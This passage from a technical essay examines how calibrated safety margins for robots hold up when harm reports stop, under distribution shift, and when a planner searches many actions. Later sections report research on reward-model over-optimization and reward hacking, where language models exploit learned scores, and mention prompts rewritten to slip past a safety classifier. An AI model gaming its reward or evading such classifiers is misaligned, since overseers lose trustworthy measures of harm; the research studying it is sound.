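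The guarantee is that, on average over calibration sets, the system fails to warn in at most the chosen share of the runs that become unsafe. It limits misses, whereas UNISafe's threshold limited false alarms. This makes it more useful to an operator who will never learn of a miss. A score that predicts unsafe runs poorly can still meet the guarantee, but only by raising many false alarms, which the operator can see.

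Feldman and colleagues tested the system on a simulated drone that did not know where the obstacles were and collided in 52% of its flights. They added a backup mode that steers towards an earlier safe flight when the planned path triggers an alert. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the drone collided in 14% of 50 flights. If every alert had led to a successful escape, the expected collision rate would have been at most 10% of 52%, or about 5%. The average over 20 repetitions was close to that.

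Treating the unsafe region as a fixed obstacle worked less well, with collisions in 32% of flights. The drone avoided the region but hit the corners of obstacles just outside it. The guarantee applies to the original policy's failures, but a policy that plans around the region fails in new places. The backup mode leaves the original policy unchanged until the first alert, so the calibration still applies up to that point.

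In the hardware test, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them, for example because the drone flew too low over a table or through a ladder. The real drone then made 30 flights with the backup mode. It flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder, although its score sometimes crossed the threshold. Feldman and colleagues had chosen the threshold to reduce the failure rate to about 5%, but 30 flights are too few to confirm that.

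### When severe harm is rare

A robot that is nearly ready for unsupervised work produces far fewer labels than drones that crash in half of their flights. For a tolerance of one violation in 1,000, the standard rule needs 999 labelled cases without a violation. A robot whose true violation rate is exactly one in 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of producing that record. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 1,000, the operator needs 2,995 cases without a violation.

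The number of labelled runs needed rises further with the severity of the harm, because the rule assigns the next case the worst possible loss, B. Suppose a run can bring down a rack with 1,000 glasses, and the operator accepts an average loss of one glass in ten runs. Then B / (n + 1) must be at most 0.1, so with B = 1,000 the operator needs at least 9,999 labelled runs (n), even if none of them breaks a glass.

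A warning system needs only nine failures to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%, but if the robot fails in one run out of 100, the supervisor has to watch about 900 runs to see that many. The rate of failures without a warning is then at most 10% of 1%, or one in 1,000, which is about what 999 clean runs would have shown. In general, P labelled runs can't establish a rate much below 1/P with either method. The supervisor can do better only by producing failures faster than they would occur at work.

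Simulation can supply labelled failures, and Feldman and colleagues recommend it where real failures would cause damage. The simulated failures still have to resemble the real ones. In one of their tests, the labelled drone flights included collisions on only one side of the room. When the drone started more often on the other side, the miss rate rose far above the intended 5%. It stayed near 5% when a quarter of the labelled flights had come from the other side. Rare kinds of harm are most likely to be missing from a small set of labels.

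The supervisor can also label earlier signs of danger, as Feldman and colleagues did when they stopped flights before a crash. In the warehouse, the supervisor might flag every run in which a rack visibly shook. That gives many more labels, but the calibrated rate is then the rate of shaking. Limiting it limits breakage only if glass rarely breaks without visible shaking, which the supervisor would have to check by opening cartons.

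Another way to get more labels is to let a model predict them. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) proves that this raises the error rate from α to at most α + β, where β here is an upper bound on how often the predicted label makes a case look easier than it is. To keep the total error rate to one in 1,000, β must be below one in 1,000, and showing that it is takes thousands of true labels.

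These replies help most at tolerances of a few per cent, where a few hundred labels are enough and calibration is the best-supported way to set the margin. At a tolerance of one in 1,000, the operator has to rely on a simulator, an early sign of danger or a proven bound, each of which depends on an assumption that the labels can't confirm. Otherwise, the operator has to keep the supervisor for longer. At 20 opened runs a day, collecting 2,995 clean cases takes 150 working days, and the racks, the loads and the robot have to stay the same throughout.

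## Whether a calibrated margin survives changed conditions

If taller cartons arrive a month after the supervisor leaves, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones, and the calibrated margin loses its guarantee. Some researchers would decide before deployment how much change to allow for and widen the margin by that amount. Others think nobody can foresee how much conditions will change, so the margin has to keep adapting while the robot works. But it can adapt only if the robot still receives some signal that the margin is wrong.

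### A margin that follows its own errors

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known adaptive method. Like ordinary calibration, adaptive conformal inference picks the margin from a ranked list of errors. But it replaces the fixed risk tolerance α with a working tolerance αₜ, which changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

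Here errₜ is 1 if case t was a violation and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size, 0.005 in the experiments. A lower αₜ selects a larger error from the list, which widens the margin. With α = 0.05, a harmless pass raises αₜ by 0.00025 and a damaging pass lowers it by 0.00475, so one damaging pass offsets 19 harmless ones.

If αₜ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite. The robot then stays parked and can do no damage, so αₜ rises again. Above 1 the margin disappears, and the resulting damage brings αₜ back down. Because αₜ can never drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the ups and downs have to balance, which means that the share of damaging passes has to approach α. Over T passes,

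|damage rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (ηT)

This bound holds however the conditions change, but it is loose at first. With α₁ = 0.05, the bound is 191/T, which allows a deviation of 19 percentage points after 1,000 passes and 2 points after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, aiming for 90% of prediction intervals to contain the true value. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed calibration missed the target badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near it. The true volatility could be observed every day, so the method could detect every error.

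Even with perfect reports, the guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary calibration. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that it covers only the average over the whole stream of cases. A robot could break glass on every pass for a week and still meet the guarantee by being overly cautious for months.

### What silence does to the rule

Now suppose the supervisor leaves and the software records every pass without a report as harmless. As before, the measured error is 0.23 m at the 32 top-heavy calibration racks and −0.04 m at the other 167. Nothing about the racks changes, but αₜ rises by 0.00025 with every pass:

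| Passes since the last report | αₜ | Margin | Share of racks damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 m | none |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.23 m | none |
| 460 | 0.165 | −0.04 m | 16% |
| 3,800 | 1.00 | no limit | up to 100% |

After 460 passes, the rule selects the 167th smallest error instead of a larger one, and the robot starts breaking glass at every top-heavy rack. If damage had been reported, the first breakage would have lowered αₜ and restored the wide margin for about a dozen passes. The robot would then have alternated between the two margins, using the thin one about 30% of the time, and the damage rate would have averaged 5%.

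Other ways of handling the silence also go wrong. If the operator freezes αₜ on the supervisor's last day, the outcome depends on which margin the robot was using then. If the alternation has already begun by that day, there is about a 30% chance that the damage rate will be 16% from then on, and otherwise it will be zero. If the software instead counts every silent pass as damaging, the robot parks after ten passes.

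Partial reporting causes a smaller error of the same kind. If warehouse staff notice one breakage in three and the rule holds the reported rate at 5%, the true rate is 15%.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, studied wrong reports in general and proved a bound that depends on the imbalance between errors reported as correct and correct cases reported as errors. In their image-classification test, each report was equally likely to be wrong whether or not the prediction was correct. Because most predictions were correct, most wrong reports were false alarms, and the method became far too cautious. Silence in the warehouse has the opposite effect, because every wrong report hides a breakage.

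Their stronger remedy is to check the reports themselves. Occasionally, the system sets its threshold so wide that an error is impossible, or so narrow that an error is certain, and compares the report with the known outcome. In the warehouse, the second check would mean driving close enough to be certain of breaking glass, then seeing whether anyone complains. If nobody ever does, the operator learns that the reports are worthless but still has no way to reconstruct the true ones.

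### Keeping a few labels

If the supervisor can come back occasionally, much of the guarantee still holds. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online calibration to labels that arrive only some of the time. In the version that *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes, the rule skips unlabelled cases and multiplies the step for a labelled one by 1/p, where p is the probability of seeing the label. If the supervisor opens the cartons after one run in 20, chosen at random, each opened carton counts 20 times, so the long-run average is still correct in expectation. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also keeps long-run coverage with intermittent labels, and its method can use prior knowledge about the errors.

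The operator has to know p, and p can't be zero. The reason a label is missing also matters. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a setting in which the true label appears only if it is on the system's list of possible labels. A missing label in that setting means the list was wrong, but a missing report in the warehouse gives no information. Late labels are less of a problem, as long as the software waits for them. If it instead counts each carton as sound until a customer opens it weeks later, a delay of 460 passes is enough to shrink the margin.

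The closest match to the warehouse is Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. At each step their system either acts or asks for the true label, but never both, so nobody ever checks an action it took. It asks at random, and each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that case. The system then shifts probability towards the thresholds that did best. Over T steps it asks in a share T^(−1/3) of them, and with M candidate thresholds the expected share of steps with a correct answer is at least

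β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where the user chooses β and every query counts as a failure. With 32 thresholds and 8,584 steps, the formula subtracts 23 percentage points from β. With a million steps it subtracts 4.7 points, and the system asks for a label only 1% of the time.

The method did better in practice than the bound. Skalse and colleagues used it to monitor prompts sent to a language model. A classifier trained only on ordinary prompts sorted each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts rewritten to slip past a safeguard. Adaptive conformal inference, which saw every label, produced somewhat shorter lists of possible labels at the same coverage, but the gap was small considering that the new method saw only about 5% of the labels.

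This is encouraging for an operator who can provide some supervision. But each query in the warehouse would take a lot of work, because the supervisor would have to find the distance at which damage begins, not just check one carton. The proof also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance and does not depend on what the system does.

### Declaring the change in advance

An operator who can't collect any more labels can instead choose a margin that holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. *Robust Validation* (2020) did this with f-divergences, a family of measures that compare the probabilities two distributions give to the same outcomes. Gibbs and Candès note that this approach, unlike their own, has to fix one conservative threshold because it has no data from which to estimate the size of the shift. The warehouse operator has no such data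 either.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses, is easier to relate to a warehouse. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains that every case may move by up to a distance ε while a share ρ of the cases may also change in any way. The operator can cover both changes by calibrating with the stricter tolerance α − ρ and then adding ε to the margin.

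Suppose the operator accepts a damage rate of 5% and declares that taller cartons may push the limit out by up to 0.1 m at every rack, and that 2% of racks may also change unpredictably. Subtracting the 2% from the 5% leaves a stricter tolerance of 3%, so the operator takes the 194th smallest of the 199 errors, which is 0.23 m. Adding the 0.1 m gives a margin of 0.33 m. The damage rate then stays within 5% as long as the changes are no larger than declared, even if the operator receives no damage reports.

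Each centimetre of ε adds one centimetre to the required margin, but once ρ reaches the tolerance α, no finite margin is enough. If α is one in 1,000, the operator would have to be sure that fewer than one rack in 1,000 had changed unpredictably. Declared shifts therefore work much better for a limited change that affects every rack than for a drastic change that affects only a few.

The operator still needs a way to arrive at the 0.1 m. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They suggest tuning it by hand or estimating it from a few examples collected under the new conditions. For conditions with no examples, they pool data from the most similar conditions. An alarm on the inputs as a whole might show that the cartons have become taller, but it would not measure how far the damage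 distance has moved.

Rahaman and colleagues also reduce the shift the margin has to cover. They assume the planner can observe a measure of the conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model, trained on data from several conditions, produces artificial prediction errors for the condition the planner currently observes. The planner calibrates on those errors, then adds an allowance for the difference between artificial and real ones.

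The test used a simulated two-lane corridor, where a car had to avoid two other moving agents under ten conditions, five of them absent from the generative model's training data. The target was 90%. When the car planned its whole route at the start, it collided often with a fixed calibration and sometimes with artificial errors but no extra allowance. With the allowance, it met the target under all ten conditions and almost never collided. Replanning at every step also prevented many of the collisions under the other methods.

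The warehouse supervisor could similarly prepare for taller cartons by testing stacks of several heights before leaving. The robot could then measure each new stack and use the matching margin. This would not help with thinner glass, which the robot can't see.

Allowing for the worst case can also make the margin larger than necessary. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, report prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method, but the smaller sets' coverage fell short of the target by 3.2 percentage points. In the warehouse, a shortfall of that size would raise a 5% damage rate to about 8%.

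### When people react to the robot

The robot itself can cause the shift. For example, workers might notice that it always keeps well away from the racks and start leaving crates in the gap. Conformal Policy Control reweights old data to account for changes in the robot's own actions, but here the workers change their behaviour as well.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a car that shares its space with a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays outside a safety radius around it. A smaller radius lets the car drive closer, which may make the pedestrian swerve further from the prediction, so that the smaller radius is no longer safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore change the radius in stages. They start with one that is known to be safe, observe many runs, and calibrate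 the radius q that those runs would have needed. Before using a smaller radius, they add the most that the change could alter the pedestrian's path:

new radius ≥ q + κ · |new radius − old radius|

Here κ, which must be below 1, measures how strongly a change in the radius feeds back through other people's reactions. If q is smaller than the old radius, the smallest new radius that satisfies the condition is (q + κ · old radius) / (1 + κ).

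In their test with simulated quadcopters, the starting radius was 8 m, the first calibration gave 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. After four more rounds, the radius had shrunk to about 1 m.

The extra term mattered in the pedestrian simulation. With it, the radius settled at about 0.78 m, and the pedestrian stayed within it in at least the intended 90% of runs. When the researchers recalibrated without the term, that share dropped to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only later. A single calibration, made before the car and the pedestrian interacted, gave a radius of about 0.54 m, and the share stayed near zero. This is strong evidence against calibrating once and then letting the agent behave differently. The quadcopter test is less informative because no method caused a collision. The other quadcopters had all learned to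 avoid collisions, so they barely reacted to the changes.

The method needs fresh observations in every round, 1,000 runs in the pedestrian test and 200 in the quadcopter test. These observations record where others moved, so a robot can collect them without receiving reports of harm. They are enough if harm means coming too close to a person, but not if it means cracked glass.

### Adapting to errors the robot can still see

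Several methods apply the adaptive rule to whatever the robot can still check. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use the error in predicting the next state. Their robot estimates hidden properties such as friction from its recent movements. When it comes near an obstacle, it samples several possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and gives each a score:

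safety score = predicted clearance − 2L · Γₜ

Adaptive conformal inference updates Γₜ, a bound on the prediction error, at each step. L is the most that the clearance can change per unit of error. If L is 1, the predicted clearance is 0.30 m and the bound is 0.05 m, the score is 0.20 m and the shield allows the action. On a slippery floor, the predictions get worse and the bound grows. Once it reaches 0.20 m, the score is −0.10 m and the shield blocks the same action. If no sampled action has a positive score, the robot takes the one with the highest score.

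Kwon and colleagues prove that the violation rate stays within the chosen level, 2% in their tests, if a safe action is always available. But the proof assumes that the bound holds with 98% probability at each step, while adaptive conformal inference guarantees this only on average over time. The shield combined with safer training gave one of the best trade-offs between reward and violations in simulated tasks with more obstacles and with friction, mass and gravity outside the training range. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when conditions go beyond the method's assumptions.

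Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, similarly adapt a safety constraint using the state the robot observes after each action. Both methods suit harms that follow from position, such as collisions. Like SPiDR's simulators, they can't reveal whether the damage distance is wrong.

Adaptive Conformal Filtering checks an estimate of safety instead of a position. The method, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), starts with a filter that, like LatentSafe, uses a learned reachability value. The filter scores the proposed action, the robot acts, and the filter computes the value again from the next camera image. If the second value is lower, the first was an overestimate. The method ranks these overestimates, uses the adaptive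 rule to pick one, and adds it to the threshold the next action must pass.

They tested the filter on CarGoal, a simulated task in which a car drives to a series of goals among obstacles. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
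| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

Most of the loss in goals reached comes from using any filter. At α = 0.2, the adaptive filter reached as many goals as the fixed one with about a quarter of the unsafe steps, and it used the fallback policy no more often. Switching from a fixed threshold to an adaptive one therefore looks like a clear gain for an operator who already has such a filter.

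The count of unsafe steps may be unreliable, however, because the table calls a step "unsafe" if the learned value is negative, and that value comes from the same network that controls the filter. If the network overestimates the value of a situation both before and after the action, the two values agree and the filter records no error. The adaptive rule then counts the step as a success and reduces the margin. With α = 0.2 and the step size from Huriot and colleagues' other experiment, 0.05, about 80 steps without a recorded error remove the extra margin. This is the same drift that silence caused in the warehouse. An operator can limit it by letting the rule widen the margin after visible errors but never narrow it below the calibrated value.

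Huriot and colleagues reply that errors in the learned value probably correlate with changes in true safety. That is plausible on a slippery floor, which makes both the robot's motion and its safety harder to predict, but much less plausible for a top-heavy load in an ordinary carton.

### An experiment that would settle it

These studies do not test the disagreement directly. Rahaman and colleagues used data from the new conditions to set their allowance, and Huriot and colleagues scored safety with the learned value. An easy first step would be to rescore the CarGoal runs with the true distances to the obstacles, which the simulator already computes.

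A decisive test would need a simulator that records true harm but hides it from the agent and its operator. Every method would receive the same labelled runs, and then the labels would stop. In some trials the floor would become slippery, in others the damage distance would increase from 0.5 to 0.7 m while all motion stayed the same, and in others both would change. The operators would declare their allowance for shift before learning which change was coming or how large it was. The experimenters would then compare the methods' true damage at equal task performance, including a method allowed to query labels in 1% to 5% of cases.

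The case for adaptation would be strong if the methods that adjust to visible errors kept true damage near α when both things changed, with smaller margins than the declared allowances required. Those methods should fail the trials in which only the damage distance changes, because nothing they observe changes. A declared allowance would pass these trials if operators regularly made it large enough without making the robot useless. If they did not, the operator would need to keep collecting a few labels.

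## Whether searching for the best action uses up the margin

Even if nothing in the warehouse changes, a calibrated margin can be too thin because of how the robot chooses its actions. Suppose the margin is wide enough for 95 in 100 passes picked at random. But the robot compares many possible passes and takes the fastest one whose predicted harm is within the limit. A dangerous pass can qualify if the model underestimates its harm. Without reports of harm, the robot can repeat that mistake every day.

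### A hundred unsafe candidates

Suppose every pass the robot considers exceeds the harm limit by 1 unit, and the model's errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. With no margin, a pass looks safe if the model underestimates its harm by at least 1 unit, or two standard deviations. The chance of that is 2.3% for a single pass. Among 100 passes, the chance that at least one looks safe is

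1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

A margin of 0.5 cuts this to about 13%, and a margin of 1 to about 0.3%.

The margin therefore has to grow with the number of candidates. The table gives the margin that keeps the chance of any unsafe pass looking safe at 1%, for Gaussian errors and for Laplace errors, which have the same standard deviation but more extreme values:

| Candidates | Margin, Gaussian errors | Margin, Laplace errors |
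|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.38 | 3.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.81 | 5.27 |

Each further hundredfold increase in candidates adds about 1.6 units with Laplace errors, but adds less each time with Gaussian errors. The margin needed for a robot that searches widely therefore depends on how common very large errors are, and a few hundred labels provide little evidence about that.

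Real candidates rarely have independent errors. A pass at 0.60 m and one at 0.61 m are nearly the same action, so the model is wrong about both or neither. If all 100 passes share one error, the chance that at least one looks safe falls back to 2.3%, but if one does, they all do. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one looks safe is about 38%. The table's candidate count is therefore best read as the number of substantially different candidates.

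An error shared by every score is harmless if the robot only ranks its options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 paper on reward hacking, points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The same error can matter for a safety limit, which compares each score with a fixed value. If the model underestimates every pass by 1 unit, it still ranks them perfectly, but all 100 unsafe passes qualify as safe.

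*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect in decision analysis. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best tends to be worse than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.85 on average. The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. For true values 1 unit apart, a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54.

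One recommended correction is a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what was known beforehand. If earlier labels show that passes of this kind exceed the limit by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the adjusted estimate lies halfway between 1 and the model's estimate. A pass then looks safe only if the model's estimate is at least 1 unit below the limit, so the margin is 1. The adjustment doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but it requires the prior knowledge to be right.

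### Underestimated costs in safe reinforcement learning

The same bias can arise while an agent learns its cost estimates. Many algorithms estimate an action's future cost partly from the lowest estimate among the actions that could follow. The minimum of several noisy estimates is on average below the true minimum, and each update passes the error back to earlier states. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimates of two well-known safe learning algorithms with average costs over 1,000 actual episodes. In several simulated environments, the estimates were consistently too low during training.

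Their remedy stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar states. This substantially reduced violations during training. It should help least with the errors that matter most to the warehouse operator, because it can't store examples of a kind of damage that nobody has ever reported.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found that underestimated cost was the main obstacle in navigation tasks where costs were rare. For some other tasks, they used several networks that each predict a range of possible costs, and discarded the lowest predictions before training on the rest. Discarding predictions could slow learning in navigation, so they used a pessimistic upper estimate instead. The bias in navigation shrank towards zero as training continued, but the agent observed its costs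 throughout. If those observations stopped early, nothing would remove the remaining bias.

### Optimizing against a learned constraint

In operations research, engineers often replace an unknown constraint with a learned model and use a solver to find the best decision that satisfies it. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, note that solvers look for extreme points, so they can exploit small errors in the model. Their method, C-MICL, adds a conformal margin that widens where the model tends to be less accurate. They prove that a decision that passes the tightened constraint also satisfies the true one with a chosen probability, and the method met its target probabilities in their experiments.

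The proof assumes that, among truly feasible decisions and among infeasible ones, the margin is as likely to cover the model's error for decisions that pass the constraint as for those that don't. This is hard to accept for infeasible decisions, because they can pass only where the margin fails to cover the error.

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibrating a margin on random inputs places no limit on how often the chosen decision is unsafe. Its construction can be adapted to the warehouse. Let u be how top-heavy a load is and v the robot's speed, both between 0 and 1, and suppose glass breaks if u + v exceeds 1. The model ignores the load and predicts breakage only if v exceeds 1, so its error is u. If all loads are equally common, calibrating at 90% gives a margin of about 0.9, which limits the speed to 0.1.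 That speed is safe for nine loads in ten. But if top-heavy loads earn more, the robot always chooses u = 1 and breaks glass on every run. Calibrating at 99% lowers the speed limit to 0.01, and the robot still breaks glass on every run.

The experiments used simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and the water network of Hanoi. A standard conformal margin covered 89% to 94% of random inputs. Yet with that margin, the solver's decisions violated the true constraint in 49%, 35% and 49% of cases, respectively, almost exactly as often as with no margin.

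There is strong evidence that the search itself caused most of the loss, rather than the models being worse near the boundary, where solvers end up. Thind and colleagues took random inputs that were as close to the boundary as the solver's decisions. In almost every run, the margin covered these inputs more often than the solver's decisions, by 12 to 70 percentage points. When they added a penalty that pulled the solver away from the boundary, coverage of its decisions rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

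### Over-optimized reward models

Developers of language models have the same problem with reward models, which score answers in place of human judges. In experiments released in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large fixed model as the true judge and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimized a language model harder against an imitation, the true judge's score for the language model's answers first rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimization.

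Newer results show that the fall can be severe but is not inevitable. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained on an automated score gave longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its score rose, but its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. They tested 65 combinations of reward model and task. The highest-scoring answers were worse than the average answer in only six combinations, all in code generation. With one reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs produced a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random.

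Their theory helps explain why results vary so much. If errors are Gaussian and equally large for good and bad answers, more search keeps improving the true quality of the chosen answer, even though its score is inflated. If extreme errors are common enough, a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, and the chosen answer is only about average. If errors are largest for the worst answers, the chosen answer can be worse than a random pick, even when the errors are Gaussian. The warehouse may resemble this last case, since the model is least accurate about top-heavy loads. A better average outcome also doesn't ensure that the chosen action stays within a limit, and in the example with 100 unsafe passes, the search had no safe pass to find.

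### Staying close to known behaviour

The most common remedy is to limit how far the optimized policy may depart from a reference policy. Developers usually measure the departure as a KL divergence, which is zero if both policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as they differ. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the limit should depend on the amount of data. With M human comparisons and a divergence limit K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

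√min{log M, K}

Letting the departure K grow much beyond log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The formula fitted the experiments closely. If an operator receives no more labels, M is fixed, so the limit on K should stay fixed too.

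Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue for a similar limit on more general grounds. They give conditions under which a very capable agent with a fixed, slightly wrong objective causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour would be safe. Constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, but finding that amount requires information about true outcomes.

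Thind and colleagues tested a simple version, in which the solver had to stay inside a box around the training data. They compared it with other methods at equal cost, measured as how much each gave up on the solver's objective. These are the shares of decisions that violated the true constraint at the largest cost they allowed (some averages cover fewer than five repetitions):

| Method | Methane reactor | Chemical plant | Water network |
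|---|---|---|---|
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| Box around the training data | 28% | 26% | 20% |
| Wider constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Ensemble of models | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Correction fitted to the solver's own decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The box did no better overall than a wider margin. Fitting the correction to errors at decisions the solver had returned worked much better, except on the water network, where the learned model was already very accurate. The correction used 2,100 extra labelled points. Retraining C-MICL's uncertainty estimate on the same points cut its violations on the reactor to 12%, but barely helped on the water network.

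### Testing what the search returns

A more reliable remedy is to finish the search first and then test the chosen policy on fresh cases with true labels. If the policy completes 300 independent runs without damage, the operator can be 95% confident that its damage rate is below 1%. This holds whether the search compared a hundred policies or a million, because the search didn't use the test cases.

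This protection weakens if the engineer keeps submitting policies until one passes. An unsafe policy has up to a 5% chance of passing the test, so the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe policies passes can reach 64%. To keep that combined chance to 5%, each unsafe policy must have at most a 0.25% chance of passing, which requires 597 clean runs instead of 300.

Thind and colleagues' procedure, selected-risk calibration, includes this correction. They chose 40 margins using separate data, then let the solver make 300 new decisions with each and checked them against the true constraint. They certified that a margin kept violations below 12% only if at most 19 of its 300 decisions violated the constraint. This limit is stricter than 36, which is 12% of 300, to allow for chance and for testing 40 margins. They then checked 22 of the certified margins on further new problems, and none had a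 violation rate above 5%. The eight rejected margins they checked all had rates above 12%. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 checks of the true constraint.

Thomas and colleagues (2019) designed what they call Seldonian algorithms, which use part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it, and return "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this to language models. They trained a model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its harm within a limit. They then computed an upper confidence bound on the model's average harm over held-out prompts and released it only if the bound was acceptable.

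The weakness is that a learned cost model scored the harm in both training and the safety test. If the language model has found answers whose harm the cost model underestimates, it will produce more of them on fresh prompts and still pass the test, so the guarantee covers only predicted harm. In 30 trials, the method never returned a model that was unsafe by this measure. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, compared its answers with an earlier method's 100 times and judged them more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%. That is some evidence of a real improvement, but it doesn't establish a limit on true harm. To establish one for the warehouse robot, the supervisor has to open the cartons during the final test.

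### Not always taking the best

Another option is to search less hard for the top score. Suppose the robot can choose from the earlier 100 unsafe passes and 900 slower, safe ones. The model correctly accepts all 900 safe passes and, on average, wrongly accepts 2.3 unsafe ones. A robot that takes the fastest accepted pass chooses an unsafe one 90% of the time. If it picks at random among the 100 fastest accepted passes, the rate is about 2.3%, and if it picks at random among all accepted passes, about 0.25%. Picking at random makes the robot slower, since it often ignores a faster pass that is safe.

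*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this idea for language models. Its method, HedgeTune, adjusts how strongly selection favours high scores, and it outperformed ordinary best-of-N selection. In Gui and colleagues' six problem cases, a softer selection rule and a cap on N each gained 9.2 percentage points over always taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers. Gui and colleagues chose the cap using labelled answers, so an operator would have to choose it before the labels stop.

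Prinster and colleagues choose actions at random and cap the likelihood ratios, which limits departure from the reference distribution and keeps reweighting possible. Thind and colleagues show that reweighting fails when a solver always returns a point exactly on the learned boundary, because random calibration data almost never fall there.

### How exposed each approach is

Searching for the best action does not use up the margin if a proven error bound holds for all actions at once, because the bound then covers whichever action is chosen. The 0.1 m tube around the warehouse robot's path meets this condition. A bound that holds for each action separately with 99% probability does not meet it, and neither does a tube fitted to cover 90% of simulated errors, like the one for the hopping robot ARCHER.

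Pessimistic estimates of harm protect the agent as long as the models make different mistakes. Suppose a pass has to look safe to five models to qualify. The chance that any of the 100 unsafe passes qualifies is below one in a million if the models' errors are independent, but still 90% if all five make the same errors.

Penalizing unfamiliar actions keeps the search away from places where large errors are likely. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N selection on school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell as N grew. With a penalty on unfamiliar answers, accuracy kept improving. But the search can still find dangerous actions that the detector doesn't flag as unfamiliar.

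Calibration is the approach most exposed to this problem if its labels come from random or recorded actions, but one of the least exposed if they come from actions the finished system chooses. The supervisor should therefore spend the last weeks opening cartons from runs that the final planner selected with its margin switched on. After that, the operator should not change the planner, because even moving it to a faster computer that compares ten times as many routes would require a new round of labels.

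## Whether other signals can replace reports of harm

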